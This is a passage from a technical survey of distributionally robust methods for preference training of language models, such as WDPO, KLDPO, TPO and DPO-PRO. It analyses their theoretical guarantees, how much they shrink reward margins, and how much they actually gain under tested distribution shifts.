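This is ridge regression with penalty μ, which goes from zero to infinity as the radius grows. The robust estimate at its best radius is therefore as accurate as the best ridge estimate, whose error has a known formula. The table uses that formula to give the squared error per weight in the simulation setting of Aolaritei and colleagues, where the squared weights average 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the feature vectors are normally distributed with a typical length of 1.

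| Features per example | Least squares, and so the adjusted estimate | Robust estimate at the best radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001010 | 0.001009 |
| 0.41 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | not unique | 0.35 |

With 100 examples per feature, the best radius lowers the error by only 0.1%, in line with Lam's theorem. With 1.25 examples per feature, the best radius halves the error, but the adjustment then doubles it, which undoes the gain. The best radius in that case is only about 0.43/√n, so the adjustment is not made safe by a radius that shrinks as n grows.

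The second row has the same ratio as a reward model with 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons. Preference data are also noisier than this simulation. If the noise variance is 1, the error in the second row falls from 0.69 to 0.36. These figures are for linear regression and do not carry over exactly to logistic loss. But Aolaritei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in high dimensions the ordinary logistic estimate is biased and much more variable than the classical formulas predict. Moving a robust reward model towards ERM could then replace one bias with another and add variance.

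When most weights are zero, robust training can succeed with far more features than examples. In *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024), Xie and Huo prove that adversarial training with a separate limit on each feature comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate for prediction error. Stefansson and colleagues extend such results to every Wasserstein distance from type 2 to type ∞. With normal noise and bounded features, the average squared gap between the fitted and true predictions on the training examples shrinks like 1/√n in general, and like 1/n if the true weights are sparse and the features are not too strongly correlated. The analyst can set the radius without knowing the noise level.

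In this setting, the robust estimate works because it is biased. An estimate that fits every training example exactly also fits all of the noise, so its error by the same measure equals the average squared noise and does not shrink.

### When to adjust

The adjustment makes sense when a developer wants the parameters themselves, has many comparisons per feature, and expects no shift. An example is measuring how much annotators value cited sources, with a few dozen features and tens of thousands of comparisons. But a developer who has the full dataset could just run ERM.

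The formula is more useful when a researcher can no longer run ERM. For example, a researcher who received a robust reward model, its radius and the response pairs, but not the labels, could use the formula to approximately recover the ERM weights.

If the developer chose the radius to withstand an expected change in users, adjusting the deployed reward model undoes that protection. The developer can still report adjusted or ERM weights as a description of the annotators while deploying the robust ones. If the robust model is too cautious, reducing the radius is a more direct fix. Adding back only part of the correction has nearly the same effect, since adding back half is equivalent, to first order, to halving the radius.

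## How have preference-training objectives been made robust?

Researchers have built robust versions of DPO, reward modelling and policy training by assuming that an adversary can change some part of the preference data within a set limit, then training against the worst change. The methods differ mainly in which part the adversary can change. Some let it change the whole comparison, and others only the prompts or the labels. Several only let it reweight the training examples.

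### A ball around whole comparisons

Xu and colleagues minimize the worst-case DPO loss over a ball of distributions around the training data, where each data point is a whole comparison. The adversary can alter the prompt, the responses and the label, separately or together, within a single budget. A Wasserstein ball gives Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), and a Kullback-Leibler ball gives KLDPO. The definition of WDPO does not specify the transport cost, so whether a flipped label counts as a larger change than a reworded prompt depends on the cost chosen.

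A developer can't solve the min-max problem directly, because the adversary's distribution has no parameters to adjust and the dataset contains no samples from it. Both algorithms therefore approximate the problem. WDPO uses the average DPO loss plus the gradient penalty for a ball of radius ρ. Text is discrete, so an implementation has to take the gradient with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The label is also discrete, and the algorithm receives each pair as a preferred and a rejected response, so the penalty doesn't account for flipped labels, even though the ball includes distributions that contain them.

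Xu and colleagues justify the penalty when the radius ρ shrinks like 1/√n, but their algorithm keeps ρ constant. If ρ is large enough to cover a real change in users, the penalised loss may approximate the worst-case risk poorly, no matter how large the dataset is.

If the policy and reference model are both log-linear and we measure distance between feature differences, WDPO's penalty is the same as for a linear reward model, with β(θ − θ_ref) in place of θ. WDPO therefore pulls the policy towards the reference model, as the KL penalty in preference training already does.

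KLDPO reweights the comparisons. At each step, the algorithm gives comparison i a weight proportional to

exp( (ℓᵢ − average loss) / τ )

and updates θ to reduce the weighted loss. Take three comparisons in which the model's reward difference in favour of the preferred response is 2, 0 and −2. Their losses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. With τ = 1, the weights are 10%, 17% and 73%, and the average loss rises from 0.98 to 1.68. With τ = 0.1, the third comparison has practically all the weight. For a KL ball of fixed radius, τ would have to change as the losses change. The algorithm keeps τ constant instead, so the radius varies during training.

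### What the WDPO theorem bounds

The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to log-linear policies whose feature vectors have length at most 1 and whose parameters have length at most B. It also requires data coverage, which means that in every direction the average squared feature difference is at least some λ > 0. This must hold for every distribution in the ball. Write θ_W for the population robust solution, the parameters that minimise the worst-case risk over a ball around the true training distribution. The WDPO estimate θₙ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − α,

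‖θₙ − θ_W‖² ≤ √( 8K² log(2/α) / (γ²λ²n) )

Here K = log(1 + e^(4βB)) is the largest possible DPO loss, and γ = β² σ(4βB)(1 − σ(4βB)) is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

The proof first uses duality and a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities to show that the worst-case risk around the sample is within order 1/√n of the worst-case risk around the true distribution. Coverage makes the worst-case risk curve upward in every direction, so the squared distance between the estimate and θ_W is also at most of order 1/√n, and the distance is at most of order n^(−1/4). For ordinary DPO, the gradient of the average loss has a closed form, and bounding it directly gives n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for WDPO and four times as many for DPO. KLDPO has the same n^(−1/4) rate as WDPO, with a constant that grows exponentially with the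 largest possible loss.

The theorem guarantees convergence to θ_W even if θ_W gives a poor policy. In the one-feature Bradley-Terry example, annotators prefer the response with the feature 73.1% of the time, so the feature difference between the preferred and rejected responses averages 0.46. At a type-2 radius of 0.5, an adversary that can change feature differences but not labels can push this average below zero, and the best robust policy is then the reference model. Coverage still holds at this radius, so the theorem guarantees that WDPO converges to the reference model and learns nothing from the comparisons.

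The proof shows that the worst-case risk of the WDPO estimate approaches the lowest attainable value, which limits the loss on every population in the ball. The theorem itself does not bound the loss for any particular group of new users, and DPO could still have a lower loss on the population actually encountered.

Coverage also rules out large balls when there are many features. No feature difference is longer than 2, so with m features, some direction has an average squared difference of at most 4/m. An adversary who moves feature differences can erase all variation in that direction within a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 2/√m, so coverage fails at that radius or any larger one. For 4,096 features, this radius is about 0.031.

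The same limit on λ makes the bound depend on the number of features, even though that number doesn't appear in it. At 95% confidence and with the most favourable β, B and λ, the bound drops below 2B, the largest distance the parameter limits allow, only after about 72,000 comparisons for ten features and about 12 billion for 4,096 features.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also find a gap in the proof. The inequality for averages holds for a θ and a dual multiplier chosen in advance, but the proof applies it to values fitted to the same data. Their own proofs cover all values of θ and the multiplier at once, which adds an explicit dependence on the number of features.

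The n^(−1/4) rate probably reflects the proof technique more than the estimator. If the radius shrinks like 1/√n, Xie and Huo's limit theorem implies that the robust estimate is within order 1/√n of the best parameters under the training distribution. The same is true of the population robust solution for that radius, so the two are within order 1/√n of each other. This argument requires a log-linear reference model and an adversary who can't change labels. It applies where the gradient penalty is accurate, but not to a fixed radius.

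Sahu and Wells claim in their introduction that, for a fixed radius, the faster rate for their own method extends to WDPO and KLDPO. Later, in their discussion, they say only that the analysis should carry over if the DPO loss meets certain conditions.

### Separate budgets for groups, prompts and labels

A single budget forces the developer to express every kind of shift in one unit. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use three sets of limits instead:

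- **Groups.** The adversary can change the mix of user groups, moving up to a fraction ρ_G of the total weight between them.
- **Prompts.** Within each group, it can move the embeddings of the prompts, at a cost of half the squared distance.
- **Labels.** For each prompt and pair of responses, it can flip up to a fraction ρ of the label's probability.

The response pairs stay fixed because the dataset was collected in advance. TPO therefore offers no direct protection when the trained model starts writing responses unlike those in the dataset.

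The three allowances are separate, so the adversary can use each in full. This makes it easy to compute the worst case in nested steps, starting with the worst labels for each pair, then the worst prompts, then the worst mix of groups. For the last step, suppose 90% of the data come from a group with a loss of 0.4 and 10% from a group with a loss of 0.9, so the average loss is 0.45. Moving 10% of the total weight from the first group to the second raises the average to 0.50.

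The label part has an exact solution. Let M be the DPO margin, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, and let φ(M) = log(1 + e^(−M)) be the loss. If the adversary flips a fraction ε of the label, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε) φ(M) + ε φ(−M) = φ(M) + ε [φ(−M) − φ(M)]

The bracket is log[(1 + e^M)/(1 + e^(−M))], which is exactly M. The loss is therefore φ(M) + εM. If M is positive, the adversary gains from every flip and uses the full fraction ρ. If M is negative, the model already disagrees with the annotator and a flip would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The robust loss is

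φ(M) + ρ max(0, M)

Under ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss on a given comparison. Here, the slope for positive M is −1/(1 + e^M) + ρ, which is zero when e^M = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The best margin is therefore

M = log( (1 − ρ)/ρ )

With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and the model's preference probability is 0.9. With ρ = 0.01, the best margin is about 4.6. Once ρ reaches one half, it is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

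For positive margins, this is the same loss as label smoothing, a standard technique that treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ρ. The policy can still change a lot within the limit on the margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e^22, or about 3.6 billion.

A separate flip budget for each comparison also differs from a budget shared across comparisons. Suppose three comparisons have margins of 0, 2 and 4. If the adversary can flip a tenth of each comparison's label mass, the average loss rises by 0.2. If it can flip a tenth of the total label mass, distributed freely across comparisons, it flips only the third comparison's label mass and the average loss rises by 0.4. The ball of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, with a finite cost for changing a label, uses a shared budget and so penalises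 only the largest margins.

For prompts, Jian and Yang use the duality formula with a fixed multiplier, as Sinha and colleagues did. In each training step, the algorithm moves the prompt embeddings by gradient ascent to raise the robust loss, increases the weights of the groups with high losses, and then updates the policy.

Their theorem, again for log-linear policies with coverage, gives a rate of n^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. If that group has 100 of the 10,000 comparisons, the rate is 0.32 before constants, compared with 0.1 for the full sample. The theorem covers the objective with a fixed multiplier, so the developer doesn't directly choose the radius for prompts. The algorithm also caps how far each prompt can move, a limit that is absent from both the original ball and the theorem.

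### Only the preference probabilities

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that robust training should guard against uncertainty in the preferences but not in the prompts and responses. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses themselves, so they understand that part of the data well and can reduce the remaining uncertainty by collecting more. More data will not remove the uncertainty in preferences, because annotators make mistakes, disagree with one another and change their minds, and a language model or reward model that stands in for them has errors of its own. An adversary that can also change prompts and responses may put weight on text that nobody would write, and training against it makes the policy needlessly cautious.

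The first half of this argument is about how well the developer knows the training data, so it doesn't show that later users will send similar prompts. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from the opposite concern, that users' prompts may differ greatly from those in training. Which kind of shift matters more depends on the application.

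The method of Kim and colleagues, DPO-PRO, needs a soft score q for each pair, which estimates the probability that people prefer the first response. The score can come from several annotators' votes, repeated judgements by a language model, or a reward model. The adversary may then replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

This is a chi-squared ball for a single yes-or-no judgement. The adversary moves p as far as it can against the model's current preference. The worst case is therefore q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model favours the first response and q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favours the second, cut off at 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.04, a score of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, but a score of 0.9 can move only between 0.84 and 0.96.

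Substituting the worst case into the DPO loss adds a penalty equal to the distance moved times the size of the model's margin. The penalty is largest when the model is confident and the evidence is weak. Because the worst case has a formula, a developer can get the exact gradient with almost no extra computation, whereas WDPO and KLDPO rely on approximations. Kim and colleagues don't prove a result about sample size.

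The ball vanishes when q is 0 or 1, so with a single yes-or-no label per pair, DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε if the developer still wants protection. Soft scores also give little protection when a reward model is confident and wrong, because its score is then close to 0 or 1 and the ball is small despite the large error.

### Robust versions of the rest of the pipeline

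Mandal and colleagues use a total variation ball to make both stages of preference training, and DPO, robust. In each training batch, the algorithm finds the worst weights within the ball and follows the weighted gradient. With a radius of 0.1 and a batch of 100 comparisons, the comparison with the highest loss gets 11% of the weight, and the ten with the lowest losses get none. In the second stage, the algorithm shifts weight towards the prompts where the policy earns the least reward. This stage takes the reward model as given, so it does not guard against errors in the rewards.

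For linear reward models, they prove that the expected worst-case loss comes within order ε of the lowest attainable, using about 1/ε² training steps with batches of about 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. That batch size looks too small when high-loss comparisons are rare. Suppose the preferred response always has a certain feature, except in one comparison in a billion, where the rejected response has it. Batches of any realistic size will almost never include the exception, so training pushes the feature's weight towards its upper limit. An adversary who knows the whole population would put 10% of the probability on the exception. If the limit is 5, the worst-case loss is then 0.51, compared with 0.33 for a weight of 2.2.

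Sahu and Wells modify REBEL, which trains a policy by regression. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Least squares then fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference between the two scores. The robust version puts a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball around each round's data, so the centre of the ball moves with the policy, whereas in robust DPO it stays at the original dataset.

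Unlike the logistic loss, the squared loss doesn't lose curvature as preferences become more certain. Sahu and Wells prove that, under extra technical conditions, the distance to each round's population robust solution shrinks like n^(−1/2) for Wasserstein and KL balls. For the chi-squared ball, they prove only a rate of n^(−1/4). Coverage must hold in every round, and it weakens as the policy becomes more certain, because two responses to the same prompt are then often nearly identical.

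*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the idea within responses. Its method, DRTO, splits each response at words the model gave a low probability, since these often mark the start of a new reasoning step. The adversary reweights the resulting spans in a batch by KL or chi-squared divergence. In the chi-squared version, the training loss is the average over spans plus √ρ times their standard deviation. The adversary can emphasise the steps where a response goes wrong, but it can't introduce a new prompt or reword an existing one.

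| Method | What the ball contains | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|
| WDPO | Changed prompts, responses and labels, from one budget | Distance to the population robust solution of order n^(−1/4) |
| KLDPO | Reweighted comparisons | The same rate with a larger constant |
| TPO | Changed group mix, moved prompts and flipped labels, with separate limits | Order n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group |
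| DPO-PRO | A changed preference probability for each pair | Exact worst case and gradient |
| Total variation RLHF | Reweighted comparisons for the reward model and DPO, reweighted prompts for the policy | For the reward model, worst-case loss within order ε of the minimum, with batches of order 1/ε² |
| Robust REBEL | Changed or reweighted prompts, responses and reward differences in each round | Order n^(−1/2) for Wasserstein and KL, n^(−1/4) for chi-squared |
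| DRTO | Reweighted spans in one batch | Exact formula for KL and an upper bound for chi-squared, for that batch only |

### What the bias does to reward margins

All the DPO variants above shrink the margins between responses by design, and we can work out by how much in a simple case. Suppose that many annotators judge each pair, a share q of them prefers the first response, and the model is flexible enough to choose a separate margin for every pair. DPO then settles on the margin that reproduces q, which is log(q/(1 − q)). The robust methods settle on smaller ones:

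- TPO's label part reproduces (1 − ρ)q instead of q, or a tie if this is below one half.
- DPO-PRO reproduces q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or again a tie if this is below one half.
- KLDPO multiplies every DPO margin by τ/(1 + τ), provided that the developer holds the weights constant when computing each gradient. The algorithm then minimises the average of exp(ℓ/τ), and setting the derivative to zero gives this factor.

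| Share preferring the first response | DPO margin | TPO, ρ = 0.1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.04 | KLDPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.10 | 3.48 | 2.30 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | no limit | no limit |

The methods' effects on preferences can be compared, although their radii cannot. TPO and DPO-PRO both treat near-even preferences as ties. TPO also shrinks strong preferences substantially, while DPO-PRO leaves them largely unchanged. These effects do not shrink with more data, because ρ and τ stay fixed. They are therefore larger relative to sampling error than the bias in Xie and Huo's theory, where the radius shrinks as the sample grows.

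In this simple case, KLDPO shrinks all margins by the same percentage, so it reaches the same policy as DPO with β multiplied by 1 + 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, a value that Xu and colleagues use, this is equivalent to raising β from 0.1 to 1.1. A real model shares parameters across pairs, so reweighting also changes which pairs it fits best. Still, a developer who compares KLDPO with DPO at the same β is partly comparing a policy that stays closer to the reference model with one that moves further from it, and should tune β for both.

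WDPO has no such table because how much it shrinks the weights depends on the features. As with other Wasserstein estimates, weights on features that rarely differ between responses generally shrink the most.

Whether the smaller margins are errors depends on who uses the model. If 73.1% of annotators prefer a response but only 66% of later users do, TPO's margin of 0.65 is about right and DPO's margin of 1 is too large. If users agree with the annotators, TPO's margin is too small and the policy stays closer to the reference model than it should.

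None of these papers removes the bias from its estimate. Jian and Yang use "debiasing" to refer to another method's correction for randomly flipped labels. Mandal and colleagues bound a different bias, the gap between the worst-case loss on a batch and on the whole population. The parameter theorems for WDPO, TPO and robust REBEL measure error as distance from the population robust solution, which has already shrunk, so this error excludes the shrinkage.

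Removing the bias would also defeat the purpose of these methods. For WDPO with log-linear policies and a small radius, Xie and Huo's adjustment would give approximately the DPO estimate. For TPO's label part, dividing the predicted probability by 1 − ρ would recover the annotators' share, except where the model predicts a tie. DPO estimates that share directly.

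## Do robust objectives help under the shifts that have been tested?

Robust preference training often does better than ordinary training when the test data differ from the training data, but usually by only a few percentage points, and some models do worse. Similar gains often appear without any shift, so the robust objective may help partly as ordinary regularisation, by keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. None of the results below involve deliberately corrupted training labels.

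### Training on one reward and testing on another

Xu and colleagues built a small task in which they controlled the shift. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote two completions for each prompt, and a reward model scored them for anger and fear. The training labels came from a combined reward with 10% of its weight on anger and 90% on fear. After training, they gradually moved the weight towards anger and measured each policy's reward. DPO did best near the training mixture but declined sharply as anger gained weight, while WDPO and KLDPO kept a stable reward across the range.

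When the combined reward is a weighted average, this test measures only a policy's average scores for anger and fear, A and F. The policy's reward at anger weight α is αA + (1 − α)F, a straight line in α. Suppose one policy scores 0.1 on anger and 0.7 on fear, and another scores 0.4 on both. The first earns 0.64 at the training mixture and 0.1 when only anger counts, while the second earns 0.4 at every weight. A policy that hardly changed during training could also earn the same reward at every weight, if the reference model expressed both emotions equally. A larger β would also make DPO change the policy less, but Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 in every run of this task.

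Sahu and Wells repeated the task with 64 test prompts and also found that DPO's reward fell as the mixture changed. They describe the improvement from WDPO and KLDPO as modest. Their robust versions of REBEL did better, and the chi-squared version was the most stable.

In a larger test, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model with separate scores for 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. They based the labels on an equal mix of two qualities, tried three such pairs, and tested the resulting policies on five ArmoRM scores. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores for every pair. One pair was correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five test scores, so the robust policies did better even on the qualities that had determined the training labels. Overfitting during DPO's four epochs of training could explain that result, but protection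 against a shift would not.

### The leaderboard results

Xu and colleagues also tested their models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks that cover instruction-following, mathematics and other reasoning. For training, they generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Jian and Yang later ran a similar experiment with the same base models and reward model, and one epoch of training. The table gives percentages, with a range where a paper reports results for several strengths of the robust term.

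| Model and benchmark | DPO in the KLDPO experiments | WDPO | KLDPO | DPO in the TPO experiments | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction-following | 55 | 62 | 74 | 61.5 | 63.5–65.6 |
| 3B, mathematics | 8 | 6 | 19 | 21.4 | 20.1–21.1 |
| 8B, instruction-following | 62 | not tested | 72–75 | 75.4 | 77.5–79.6 |
| 8B, mathematics | 3 | not tested | 22–24 | 19.5 | 19.3–20.9 |

KLDPO's advantage over DPO in mathematics is very large in its own experiment, but mostly disappears when KLDPO is compared with the DPO baseline from the other paper. The most likely reason is that the DPO models in KLDPO's experiment lost mathematical ability during training and KLDPO prevented the loss. On the 8B model, DPO's instruction-following score also fell from 62 to 53 between the second and fourth epochs. Neither table gives the models' scores before preference training, which would show how much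 ability each method preserved. The two papers may also have used different scoring settings.

Overtraining doesn't explain all of the robust methods' gains. On the 1B model, DPO scored 48 on instruction-following after two, four and six epochs, compared with 53 to 56 for KLDPO and 49 to 52 for WDPO. KLDPO's score of 74 on the 3B model is also higher than any of the TPO results. But KLDPO lowered the 8B model's score on multistep reasoning about stories from 44 to between 34 and 36.

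KLDPO's settings suggest how it could preserve abilities. In the LLaMA experiments, β was 0.01 and τ was as low as 0.005. With this β, a pair that training has not yet affected has a loss of 0.693, and a pair for which training has already raised the log-odds of the preferred response by 10 has a loss of 0.644. DPO weights the two pairs almost equally, whereas KLDPO with τ at 0.005 gives the first about 17,000 times the weight of the second. KLDPO therefore gives almost no weight to a pair once the model has learned it better than the others in its batch. This probably limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

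The leaderboard is only an indirect test of preference shift. Its questions have correct answers or instructions that a program can check, so it measures whether a model keeps its abilities after preference training, not whether people with different preferences would like its responses.

### TPO and a second test of WDPO

Jian and Yang constructed four shifts in the emotion data. They changed the mix of six groups that a clustering algorithm had found, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the reward mixture, and then did all three at once. They measured how often each model preferred the right response, on average and in the group where that model did worst. Worst-group accuracy is the closest any of these experiments comes to a worst-case test, but it considers only six fixed groups.

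On Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO's average accuracy under the four shifts was 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points higher than DPO's, and its worst-group accuracy was 3.5 to 5.6 points higher. Without a shift, the two methods had almost the same average accuracy, but TPO's worst-group accuracy was 7.3 points higher. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, TPO had the highest average accuracy in every setting.

The same experiment is an independent test of WDPO, and the two base models gave opposite results. On Qwen, WDPO's average accuracy was 2 points below DPO's without a shift and 0.9 to 1.9 points above it with one, the trade-off the theory predicts. On LLaMA, WDPO did worse than DPO on nine of the ten measures. The tables have no standard errors, so some of these differences may be noise.

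### Moving to other datasets

Mandal and colleagues tested natural shifts rather than ones designed for the experiment. They trained Gemma-2B reward models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of response pairs.

Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 72.3%, and the best robust model, with a total variation radius of 0.2, reached 72.9%. Both figures are averages over five runs, and the difference is about one standard error. The robust model was 4.6 points more accurate on reasoning, a difference of nearly two standard errors, but 2.5 points less accurate on the harder chat comparisons, a difference of more than three. Average accuracy fell to 61% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46%, below chance, at a radius of 1.

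Large radii also made training unstable. At a radius of 0.4, reasoning accuracy averaged 52% over the five runs, with a standard error of 7 points. The one run that Mandal and colleagues analyse in detail scored at least 71% on every reasoning subset at that radius.

They also trained policies with robust versions of DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward model. They tested these policies on two other sets of comparisons, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench.

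- **PPO.** With a radius of 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench. Averaged over all six radii, however, the gain was 0.2 points on HHH and zero on MT-Bench.
- **DPO.** Every radius improved accuracy on MT-Bench, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. On HHH, the change ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 4.7.

The consistent gain for DPO on MT-Bench is good evidence that robust training can help under a natural shift. But accuracy also rose by up to 3.6 points on held-out data from Unified-Feedback. The 3.6-point gain came at a radius of 1, where the adversary puts all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss in each batch.

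In another test with a natural shift, Sahu and Wells trained on prompts from HelpSteer2, with labels from ArmoRM, and tested on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a test comparison as a win if training had made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Win rate, 1B model | Win rate, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
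| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The reported uncertainties are between 1.1 and 1.6 points. Replacing DPO with plain REBEL improved the win rate by about as much as making DPO robust.

This measure helps separate the explanations because it counts only the direction in which training moved each pair, so shrinking every margin by the same percentage would leave the win rate unchanged. If the robust methods' gains are real, they must come from changing which comparisons the model gets right. The measure doesn't cover the responses that the policies would write.

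### A change of judge

Kim and colleagues designed their experiments around noisy labels, but they also trained on clean ones. They used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and took soft preference scores from the Eurus reward model. They compared the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, first with Eurus as the judge and then with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Win rate judged by Eurus | Win rate judged by GPT-4o-mini |
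|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 43.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 40.3% |

Eurus also supplied the training scores, so the first column involves no change in preferences. The second does, because GPT-4o-mini's preferences differ from those of Eurus. DPO-PRO with a small radius gained under Eurus and lost slightly under GPT-4o-mini, the reverse of what a robust method should do. The switch to GPT-4o-mini is the only natural change of preferences in the experiment, although Kim and colleagues treat it as another measure of quality rather than as a shift.

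On a second task, DPO-PRO did worse than DPO when the radius was too large. The model wrote reward functions for deciding which participants in a maternal health programme should receive phone calls. With clean labels and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons, compared with 55.0% for DPO.

### Mathematics and code

Jin and colleagues compared DRTO with Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the non-robust method it extends. They trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and tested it on five benchmarks. One contained school arithmetic similar to the training data. Two others contained the same arithmetic problems, one with an instruction to reason step by step and the other translated into Spanish. A fourth, MATH-500, contained 500 harder problems. The changes of format and language are constructed shifts, and the harder benchmark is closer to a natural one, but none of these is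 the worst-case shift for the trained model.

DRTO never did worse than RTO on these benchmarks, and its largest gain was 5.5 points. On MATH-500 it gained 4.4 points, or 22 problems. Jin and colleagues used the same radii for mathematics and code (0.1 for chi-squared and 0.01 for KL), so they are less likely to have tuned the radius to each benchmark.

On the two coding benchmarks, most of DRTO's advantage over RTO comes from avoiding a drop in performance that RTO caused, so the better baseline is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example solutions. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, supervised fine-tuning solved 69.4%, RTO solved 60.6%, and the two versions of DRTO solved 69.0% and 70.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, supervised fine-tuning and KL-DRTO both solved 40.5%, and RTO solved 37.8%.

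### Earlier results from supervised learning

Group DRO, which trains against the worst mix of known groups, had the same difficulties in supervised learning. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that it failed on large neural networks with the usual amount of regularisation. Such a network can fit every training example, so the loss is near zero in every group and reweighting the groups has little effect. Adding early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on the weights raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task.

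The same problem can affect preference data. If each pair has one label and the language model is large enough, training can push the loss on every comparison towards zero. An adversary that only reweights comparisons then loses its influence, unless something else stops the model from fitting them all.

Later benchmarks compared robust methods with carefully tuned ERM. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, which trains image classifiers on some domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on another, such as sketches. When every method was tuned the same way, none, including Group DRO, beat ERM by more than one point on average. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found something similar for tabular data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy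 before and after a shift, but partly by lowering accuracy before it.

These studies predate current language models, but Jian and Yang's experiments include a more recent test. One variant of TPO has only the adversary over groups, so it amounts to Group DRO with the DPO loss. When the mix of groups changed, its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points higher than DPO's on Qwen and 0.05 points lower on LLaMA. The adversary may have made so little difference because the groups came from a clustering algorithm. The image tasks contained groups in which a misleading cue, such as the background, pointed to the wrong answer, and clustering is not designed to find such groups.

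### Why the gains are small and inconsistent

The shift in a test may fall outside the ball that the guarantee covers. An adversary that reweights parts of English answers can't produce a Spanish problem, so DRTO's guarantee doesn't cover the translated benchmark. WDPO has a similar mismatch in the emotion task, because its penalty responds to small changes in the text's embeddings, while the test changed how a judge would rank the same text. If either method still improves results on these tests, its guarantee doesn't explain the improvement.

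The algorithm may also differ from the theory. Xu and colleagues found the root-mean-square gradient too noisy on small batches, so they penalised the average squared gradient instead. For small moves, a penalty of ρ times the squared gradient is equivalent to fixing the multiplier at λ = 1/(4ρ), as in the adversarial training of Sinha and colleagues. The radius is then 2ρ times the root-mean-square gradient, so it changes throughout training. The robustness parameter the paper reports for WDPO is therefore not the radius of a fixed ball.

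Regularisation could explain gains that appear without a shift. A robust estimate should lose a little accuracy when the data don't shift and gain some under a harmful shift, whereas a penalty that prevents overfitting should help in both cases. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the non-robust method.

| Method and measure | Without a shift | With a shift |
|---|---|---|
| WDPO on Qwen, average accuracy | −2.0 | +0.9 to +1.9 |
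| WDPO on LLaMA, average accuracy | −1.2 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| TPO on Qwen, average accuracy | +0.1 | +2.3 to +2.8 |
| TPO on Qwen, worst group | +7.3 | +3.5 to +5.6 |
| Total variation PPO, radius 0.1 | 0.0 | +1.2 and +1.7 |
| Total variation DPO, radius 0.8 | +3.5 | +1.4 and +2.4 |

WDPO on Qwen best fits the pattern expected of robustness, and TPO's average accuracy comes close to fitting it. The gains in TPO's worst-group accuracy and from total variation DPO look more like regularisation, because they were largest when nothing had shifted. Both effects may be present. The objectives themselves also link robustness to regularisation. KLDPO can act like DPO with a larger β, TPO's label term is label smoothing for positive margins, and DPO-PRO adds a penalty on confident predictions. Lam's theorem that penalties can't improve on ERM without a shift doesn't rule out regularisation gains here,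 because it assumes far more examples than parameters.

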